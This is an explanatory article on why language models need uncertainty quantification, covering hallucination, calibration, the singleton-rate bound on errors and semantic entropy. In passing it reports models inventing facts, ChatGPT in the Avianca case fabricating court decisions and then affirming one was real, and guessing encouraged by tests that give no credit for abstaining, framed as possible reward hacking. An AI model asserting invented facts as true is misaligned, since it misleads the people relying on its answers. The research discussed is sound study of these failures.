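# Why Language Models Need Uncertainty Quantification: Hallucination, Miscalibration, Data Contamination and Unreliable Explanations

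## What it means for a language model to know when it does not know

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Many of a model's answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as well. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) is the field of research that tries to estimate, as a number, how far people can rely on a model's output or on a measurement of the model.

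Researchers usually justify uncertainty quantification by citing four ways that language models fail. Models hallucinate, which means they present plausible falsehoods or unsupported statements as fact. They are miscalibrated, which means their confidence does not match their accuracy. Data contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data, may inflate their test scores. Finally, their explanations may be unfaithful, since a convincing account of an answer may not describe what produced it.

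When researchers write that a model "knows when it does not know", they mean that some computable quantity differs between the model's wrong answers and its right ones. They are not claiming that the model is aware.

### How an answer comes about

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding tokens. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again, and so on to the end of the answer. The probability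 of the complete answer is the product of the steps:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts a language model to give high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. This produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Nearly all of the pretraining text is fluent, but very few pages mention any particular fact, so the model gets much more practice at fluency than at that fact.

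Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, which is the eighth digit; the seventh is 5. The answer is equally good English whether the digit is right or wrong. Any uncertainty in the calculation would have been in the probabilities at a single token, and the printed text shows the token without its probability.

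They also asked for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably an invented person. The model named *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, but an internet search found no such book. When they asked how confident it was, the model produced an apology and a second title, *The Jewish Cookbook*, a real book by Leah Koenig.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one specific answer is correct. Uncertainty is how widely belief is spread over all the possible answers to a question. Many papers use the words interchangeably, as Shorinwa and colleagues do for simplicity. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish confidence, C(x, s), which depends on the question x and the answer s, from uncertainty, U(x), which depends on the question alone. The standard measure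 of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y.

A model's uncertainty, measured here by entropy, can change while its confidence in an answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6 and a single rival 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits. If eight rivals have 0.05 each instead, confidence in the top answer is still 0.6, but the entropy more than doubles, to 2.17 bits. Uncertainty can also be low when confidence in the generated answer is low. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia and Sydney 0.05, its uncertainty is low, but sampling will produce "Sydney", an answer with a confidence of 0.05, about one time in twenty. Liu and colleagues note that this combination is unusual in ordinary classification but common in text generation, because sampling sometimes selects unlikely answers.

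Uncertainty also differs by source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could reduce it, as with the digit of √2. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world itself, and more training data cannot remove it, as with tomorrow's temperature. In language, aleatoric uncertainty is often ambiguity. In the doctoral thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) gives the example of translating "the doctor is here" into Spanish. The translation requires a gender that the English does not specify, so "el doctor" and "la doctora" are both acceptable.

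Statisticians have a neat way of splitting the two, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set out in full. Instead of one model, consider many versions of it, all compatible with the training data. Then

total entropy = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions

and the within-version term is aleatoric while the disagreement is epistemic. Picture ten versions predicting a coin toss. If each gives heads 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five are certain of heads and five are certain of tails, the total is again 1 bit, but now every version is sure of itself and the whole bit is epistemic.

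This works less well for large language models, because hardly anyone can afford ten of them. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that these models have too many parameters, which are often too inaccessible, for the usual approximations. Following earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, they also stress that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setup. Two categories that overlap when a model sees one feature may separate cleanly once it sees a second, so uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. In practice, most scores combine the two kinds of uncertainty, even though missing knowledge calls for looking something up and ambiguity calls for asking the user what they meant.

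### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest confidence score is the product of the token probabilities, which requires no generation beyond the answer itself. The developer has to expose those probabilities, though, and some do not. The raw product also penalises longer answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, with no more reason for doubt at any one step, so researchers often normalise by length. Paraphrases are harder to correct for. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but a model that splits its probability between them looks unsure about an amount it gives every time.

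Another approach, called P(True), gives the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Paraphrase matters much less here because the score measures the probability of a verdict, not of a particular wording. However, the same model produces and evaluates the answer, so it may fail to recognize its own mistake.

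Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in its answer, in words or as a number. It works on any chatbot without access to the model's internals, but it is rather crude. Ulmer prompted models to choose from a seven-step scale from "Very Low" to "Very High", then converted the words to numbers (0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.65, 0.7 and 1), a choice Ulmer calls "somewhat arbitrary". Vicuna v1.5, a small open model, gave a usable confidence rating from the scale for only 19% of one set of trivia questions.

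The remaining source is agreement among repeated samples. If a model answers the same question ten times with sampling switched on and eight replies give Canberra, Canberra scores 0.8. This method also works from outside the model, but it takes ten times the computation and needs some way to decide which replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, uses a second model for this. The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small open model's sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong, so the spread of meanings did not reveal the error.

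### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score should have two distinct properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

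ECE = Σ over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take 100 answers. Sixty carry a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. Forty carry 0.6, and 24 of those are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

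The ECE is 0.09, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group.

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.69 to each of the same 100 answers, and 69 are right, then all the answers fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.69. The ECE is zero, which indicates perfect calibration, but the confidence scores can't help find the wrong answers because every answer has the same score.

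Measuring discrimination reveals the problem. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gets 1. The constant 0.69 produces only ties, so it gets 0.5. The miscalibrated scores in the table get 0.58, which is low but still useful. Someone with time to check 40 of the 100 answers could check the 40 marked 0.6 and find 16 of the 31 errors. With the constant score, they would have to pick at random and would find about 12.

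A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it would have an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.3. Anyone with a set of graded answers could easily repair it by mapping 0.98 to "wrong". Rescaling can improve calibration, but it does not change how the scores rank the answers, so it cannot make a constant score separate right answers from wrong ones.

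Ulmer found something close to the constant score in practice. He had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, state its confidence as a percentage on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The ECE was an excellent 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.63. Ulmer explains that the model kept repeating the same high percentages, which were about right because the questions were easy. On CoQA, where the questions concern a given passage, the same method had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.54. A separate small model that Ulmer trained to predict GPT-3.5's errors had worse calibration on TriviaQA (ECE 0.06) but better discrimination (AUROC 0.72). Which score is better depends on whether the user wants confidence that matches accuracy on average or a way to pick out the answers to check.

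Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is the simplest use of a score, since it only requires withholding answers that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the model in the table would answer 60 questions instead of 100 and be right on 75% of them instead of 69%. It would withhold 16 wrong answers and 24 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

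### Where the four failures come from

The list of four is a composite. Its parts come from different corners of the literature, and they get very unequal attention.

Hallucination gets by far the most attention. Kang and colleagues put it in their title and treat UQ as a tool for detecting it. Shorinwa and colleagues lead with it and put miscalibration second, with the example of a model that output a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, followed by a claim to be "100% confident". Liu and colleagues open with plausible but incorrect outputs and cite a finding that over 30% of answers to medical questions contained factual errors. Two years after Shorinwa's survey, Liang and colleagues still start from hallucination and overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) instead lists calibration, evaluation and hallucination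 as statistical problems, without making any one of them the reason for the others.

Contamination hardly features as a motive for uncertainty quantification, and none of these four surveys mentions it in the introduction. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024), a critical review of the field, lists a paper on contamination in its bibliography. Ulmer's thesis discusses contamination as part of experimental method, where closed models make results hard to trust. A footnote adds that GPT-3.5's higher accuracy might reflect a better model, leaked test data or overlapping questions, and that Ulmer cannot tell which.

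Unfaithful explanations also receive only brief attention. Ulmer acknowledges evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the real reasons for its answer, but still uses it as a possible clue to whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues include a category of "reasoning uncertainty", but it concerns whether the steps lead to a sound answer, not whether the written steps are the ones that produced it.

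UncertaiNLP, the field's own workshop, has much the same priorities. It first met in Malta in 2024, with Ulmer among the organisers. The *Call for papers* (2026) for its third edition lists five topics under a separate heading for hallucinations and includes calibration as one item under "Evaluation". It does not list contamination or explanations. The call's opening paragraph bases its case on the ambiguity of human language, which would exist even if models never got a fact wrong, rather than on any of the four failures.

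The imbalance is fairly reasonable, because a confidence score rates an answer and so bears directly on false answers and bad confidence. It bears less directly on contamination, which is a fault in a test, and on unfaithfulness, which is a fault in the explanation of how the model reached an answer that may itself be correct. In Liang and colleagues' comparison of seventeen earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers, sixteen treat the correctness of the answer as something for an uncertainty score to predict.

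### The argument behind the list

A list of failures does not by itself show that anyone needs a measure of uncertainty. A car with bad brakes needs new brakes before it needs a gauge for how bad they are. To get from the failures to the conclusion takes an argument, and when written out it has four premises:

1. Language models make errors, and they will go on making them.
2. The output does not show which answers are wrong.
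3. Some score that a computer can calculate does separate right answers from wrong ones.
4. Someone who receives the score acts better for having it.

All four premises have to hold, and a case that Ulmer retells illustrates the first two. In 2023 a federal court in New York found that a lawyer's filing against the airline Avianca cited six judicial decisions that appeared to be bogus. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for their research. The model had made errors, and the invented cases looked like real ones. When one of the lawyers asked whether a case was real, the model answered that it was. The case doesn't show whether some score would have been low for the invented decisions, or whether a busy lawyer would have acted on it.

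In support of the first premise, Ulmer argues that possible inputs are endless while good training text is finite, so some inputs will always lie outside what training covered. This is a reply to the objection that models now work too well to need uncertainty quantification. Ulmer was writing in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Near the start of their 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues mention language models finding counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and their next sentence is about hallucinations. The premise only requires that errors persist where they do serious harm. But a falling error rate makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, because when wrong answers are rare, most of the answers that an uncertainty score flags will be right unless the score separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

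The second premise would fail if models learned to admit when they don't know something. Ulmer doubts that better models will learn this unaided, because training a model to decline requires knowing when declining is correct, which is the original problem. This argument seems a bit too quick. Where trainers already have the answers, they can find out which questions a model gets wrong and train it to decline them. They would then need to measure whether the habit carries over to questions where they don't have the answers, as they hope. Unfaithful explanations also matter for this premise, because reading a model's stated reasoning carefully is a poor way to catch mistakes if that reasoning didn't produce the answer.

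Kang and colleagues explain the third premise by arguing that a model is more likely to make something up when it has to answer without the relevant knowledge, so a measure of missing knowledge should pick out fabrications. That is plausible for the cookbook by Jamie Feldman, but much less so for a falsehood repeated many times in the training text, which the model may state consistently. People cite miscalibration to show that better confidence scores are needed, but it is also evidence that the existing scores are not good enough. The premise requires discrimination, meaning scores that separate wrong answers from right ones, and a low ECE cannot establish that.

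The fourth premise is about people and institutions. Liu and colleagues write that a medical model could flag uncertain diagnoses for a specialist, reducing diagnostic errors by up to 41%. That figure is a possible maximum, and the relevant comparison is with what the specialist would have caught anyway. Checking an answer directly can also make a score unnecessary. In the Avianca case, looking up the six citations in a legal database would have shown whether they were real. Kang and colleagues see the advantage of UQ as not needing outside sources, which suggests that it is most useful where checking is slow, expensive or impossible. Users also need to see a score to benefit from it, and Ulmer observed in mid-2024 that none of the big commercial models offered them any uncertainty estimate. Ulmer guessed that one reason might be liability, since a wrong answer with a high confidence score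 could look worse than a wrong answer alone.

Contamination and bad grading both affect whether anyone can tell if the premises hold. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC are all computed from a set of questions and a grade for each answer. If the questions were in the training data, the model may be recalling answers, and its scores may behave quite differently on questions it has not seen. Grading errors also distort the results. Suppose the grader of the 100 answers above rejects six correct ones in the upper group because of their wording. Accuracy in that group drops from 0.75 to 0.65, and the ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.15, though the model has not changed. Liang and colleagues report that papers in the field grade by different rules, some by exact match and some by meaning, often without stating the rule, and that the results are then compared as if they were equivalent.

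## Hallucination: what it is and why training produces it

Unlike most other errors, a hallucination is plausible. Readers can easily spot a misspelled word or a garbled sentence, but they cannot tell that a date of birth is wrong just by reading it.

Hallucinating is also different from lying, because it doesn't require the model to hold any belief, let alone one that contradicts what it says. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Because the dates differ, they look like guesses rather than an attempt to hide a date the model knew.

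Some falsehoods come from the training text. If thousands of web pages repeat a conspiracy theory, a model that repeats it is reproducing its training text accurately. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and mostly set it aside, because they want to know why a model trained only on true statements would still produce falsehoods.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the invented birthdays did.

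The counting error and the birthday error have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, so a better model can fix this error. However good a model is, it cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, so it has to look the date up or abstain.

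Definitions of hallucination differ. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, report a conventional usage in which an extrinsic hallucination is anything that the input cannot verify. A true detail that a summary adds to an article is a hallucination in this sense, but not if the test is truth about the world. A popular myth is a hallucination if the test is truth, but not if the test is support from the training text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat hallucination as a gap between confidence and correctness, which suggests that a wrong birthday offered as a wild guess would hardly count. Hallucination rates from tests that use different definitions are not comparable.

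### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that next-word training pushes a model towards hallucination even when every training text is true (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the preprint). The claim needs a proof because some models never produce a falsehood, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only recites its true training data.

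The proof compares generating text with judging whether it is valid. It splits all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the pretraining data contain only valid texts. The is-it-valid problem is to label each text in a test set as valid or an error. Half the test items are valid texts, sampled with the same frequencies as in pretraining, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

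Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. (If the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors, each would get exactly 1/|E|.) The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and the result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

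Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts per error, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability that the pretraining distribution gives them.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to the classifier's error rate.

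Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share r of the pretraining distribution, and so r/2 of the test. The model puts at least r − δ of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, can be on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, must be on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

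The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a model generates birthday statements about 1,000 people and has learned nothing about any of them, so all 365,000 possible statements are equally likely. Each has probability 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every statement, which is right for all the errors and wrong for all the valid statements, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

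A model that always outputs "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the bound because its δ is large. It puts all its probability on a text that appears only some of the time in the pretraining data, and the resulting δ lowers the bound to just below zero.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one constant and renormalising would reduce the training loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. But a small δ is a weak condition, because δ measures calibration at only one threshold, whereas ECE measures it at many levels of confidence. Even the uninformed birthday model has a δ of zero.

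The bound ties the rate of generated errors to the rate of wrong labels, so it shows that models hallucinate often only where the labels are often wrong. Labels for spelling are mostly right, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Labels can be wrong because the model is too simple. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", so it must err at least half the time across that sentence and the same sentence beginning with "He". Labels can also be wrong because there is no pattern to learn.

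### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a rate from the training data. They assume that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, so that Einstein's birthday gives no help with anyone else's. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with either the right answer or an abstention. A singleton is a question that the data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

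err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know".

Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and N = 10⁸:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

So the model errs on at least 18% of questions, minus δ. The paper rounds this to "at least 20%" in its prose. With a million examples, the same calculation gives under 8%, and with fewer than about 300,000 the bound is negative and so uninformative. The theorem also shows that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, which is 20.1% in this example. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such data is therefore between 18% and 20.1%.

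The idea of predicting errors from facts seen once comes from Alan Turing's estimate of how much of a population a sample has missed. If one example is drawn at random from the training data, the rest of the data fail to answer its question exactly when the example is a singleton, meaning that its fact appears only once. This happens 20% of the time, so the training data should also fail to answer about 20% of new questions from the same source. The forced errors fall on these unanswered questions, since a model could memorise all the singletons.

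The singleton rate is also a fraction of examples, not of people. If 20 people appear once each in a set of 100 examples and ten others appear eight times each, the rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the people appear only once.

The theorem also assumes that the training data are free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these conditions fail. Dropping the assumption that facts are arbitrary would have the opposite effect, because any pattern that links one answer to another would let a model do better than the bound.

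The theory fits facts such as country capitals. They appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. It fits references to books and articles less well. Kalai and colleagues point out that web pages, CVs and other papers mention the same publication many times, which should make singletons rare, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They may well be right, in which case the singleton theorem probably doesn't explain the invented court decisions in the Avianca case.

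### Two senses of calibration

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presented an earlier form of the theorem, without prompts or abstentions. The result seems to be a problem for uncertainty quantification, because much of the field's work aims to make models calibrated.

The apparent conflict comes from two different uses of the word "calibration". In the theorem, a model is calibrated if the probabilities with which it generates texts match, on average, how often those texts occur. In uncertainty quantification, calibration is about the confidence that a model attaches to an answer. Hu and colleagues draw a similar line between sampled outcomes and confidence in a claim, and they cite evidence that the two can differ. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly state the figure, but its probability of generating "heads" does not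 match it.

In the earlier example of a person whose birthday is unknown, a model that picks each of the 365 dates equally often is calibrated in what it generates. If it also reports a confidence of 0.27% each time, its confidence is calibrated too, but the date it gives is still wrong 364 times out of 365.

If the model abstains instead, it no longer gives false dates, and the confidence it reports for the questions it does answer can be as well calibrated as before. Only the calibration of its generated text gets worse, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. This doesn't harm the user, so Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", meaning calibration in the theorem's sense. They also note that a low calibration error for confidence doesn't prevent hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always reports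 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The two senses do overlap in base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed in meaning. It tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence matched accuracy well, although nobody had trained the models for it. The spread of a base model's answers therefore provides some of the information needed to decide when it should abstain. If its sampled answers for a person's birthday fall on many different dates, the model should decline to give one. The match between confidence and accuracy did not hold in models post-trained with reinforcement learning.

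### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues make a much broader claim, that no computable language model can avoid hallucinating. Their proof uses Cantor's diagonalization. They list all the models, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

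The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It fixes the models first and then constructs a truth that each of them gets wrong somewhere. For a pocket calculator, this would mean constructing a world in which some sum, such as 3 + 8, has an answer other than 11. The proof therefore shows that no training procedure can learn every possible truth, but not that a given model must be wrong about the actual world.

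Failing on "infinitely many questions" is also less alarming than it sounds. Suppose users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time and so on. A model that fails on every question from s₁₀₀₀ onwards fails on infinitely many, but users will almost certainly never ask one of them. Suzuki and colleagues make this kind of distinction in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), which accepts the theorem but denies its importance.

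Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that language models cannot do. For example, a model whose running time grows only polynomially cannot list all strings of length n made from two letters, because there are 2ⁿ of them, or about a million billion when n = 50. But a model can decline to produce the list without saying anything false.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that never hallucinates. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Xu and colleagues concede part of this argument, accepting that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge.

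The database and calculator show that a model can avoid hallucinating, but they would not make a useful chatbot. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider models that go beyond their training data, using Kalai and Vempala's original framework, where all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true statements are very rare. They show that in this framework, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Most of that probability falls on false statements if the model spreads it widely, and if the model concentrates it on one statement, that statement is probably false. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

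The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this assumption leaves essentially no room for discovery. They add a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If half the frontier statements a model generates are true, it makes one discovery for every hallucination there, and if a tenth are true, it makes one for every nine. On this account, a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would avoid these hallucinations but also give up the discoveries.

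### Tests of the singleton result

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films each. They moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, and hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows hallucination to rise only half as much as the singleton rate if miscalibration also grows, which it did. But they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly, because the exact coefficients varied from model to model.

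They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the counterintuitive implication that worse calibration can reduce hallucination. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training made T5-Small overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. Evidently only some kinds of miscalibration reduce hallucination, and the theorem does not specify which.

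This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but rather thin evidence for its size in current models, because the models tested are old and small and the biographies contain the arbitrary facts that the theorem assumes. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem being tested.

Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram-style experiment and added one with about 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was factually accurate. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models, and testing it is hard because developers rarely release the training data of commercial models.

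Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by measuring discoveries instead of hallucinations. They trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes with specified properties, and counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that postdated the model's training. Models made more discoveries when their training set contained more singletons, but the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. This supports the idea that singletons govern how much a model generates beyond its training data. Removing singletons to reduce hallucination might therefore also reduce discoveries.

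*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a different criticism, observing that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them experimentally. The singleton theorem covers missing knowledge in base models. Post-training reduces hallucination in the models most people use, and Kalai and colleagues blame much of what remains on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

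### What follows for the first premise

The first premise, that language models will keep making errors, rested on Ulmer's point that training cannot cover every input. The singleton theorem quantifies the resulting error rate, but only for base models and only for facts that nothing else in the data helps to predict.

For deployed assistants, the theory supports the weaker premise that some questions will always lie beyond what a model has learned. Even a better model can't learn a birthday that is missing from its training data, so whether the user gets a false date depends on whether the model looks it up, abstains or guesses. Such questions strengthen the case for uncertainty quantification, because a model can avoid these errors and still be useful only if something separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Errors like the miscounted Ds add little to that case, since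 a better model removes them without any measure of uncertainty.

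## Whether uncertainty scores reveal hallucinations

When a person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, the model can only guess, and its guesses tend to vary between attempts. Several methods use this variation to detect hallucinations. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

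"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" claims to detect only some hallucinations, which it calls confabulations. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, it sometimes gives the right answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training text.

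### How semantic entropy works

The algorithm first asks the model the same question several times with sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples in their main experiments. It then groups the answers that mean the same. To do this, a second language model judges whether one answer entails another, which means that if the first is true in the context of the question, the second must be true too. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. Finally, the algorithm computes the entropy over the groups:

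SE = −Σ P(group) × log₂ P(group)

The standard version calculates P(group) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples that fall in the group, so it needs no access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose ten samples for the sotorasib question come out like this:

| Meaning | Samples | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
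| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| EGFR, a different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.3 bits. If all ten samples were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This would be true even if all ten were ways of writing "KRAS G12C", in which case the semantic entropy would be zero.

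The question has only one right answer, so at most one group of samples can be right. Whichever group that is, at least four of these ten samples are wrong. Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that they are right, because the model may repeat one wrong answer.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so a user would see the same score of 1.3 bits whether the model answered "KRAS G12C" or "EGFR".

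The grouping step can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The algorithm groups answers only if each entails the other, and the year doesn't entail the full date, so it put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple arithmetic. They took 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. For each question, they generated a separate answer with very little randomness, graded it, and checked whether the entropy of the ten samples predicted the grade.

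Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, so the grouping accounts for about a third of the improvement over chance. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687.

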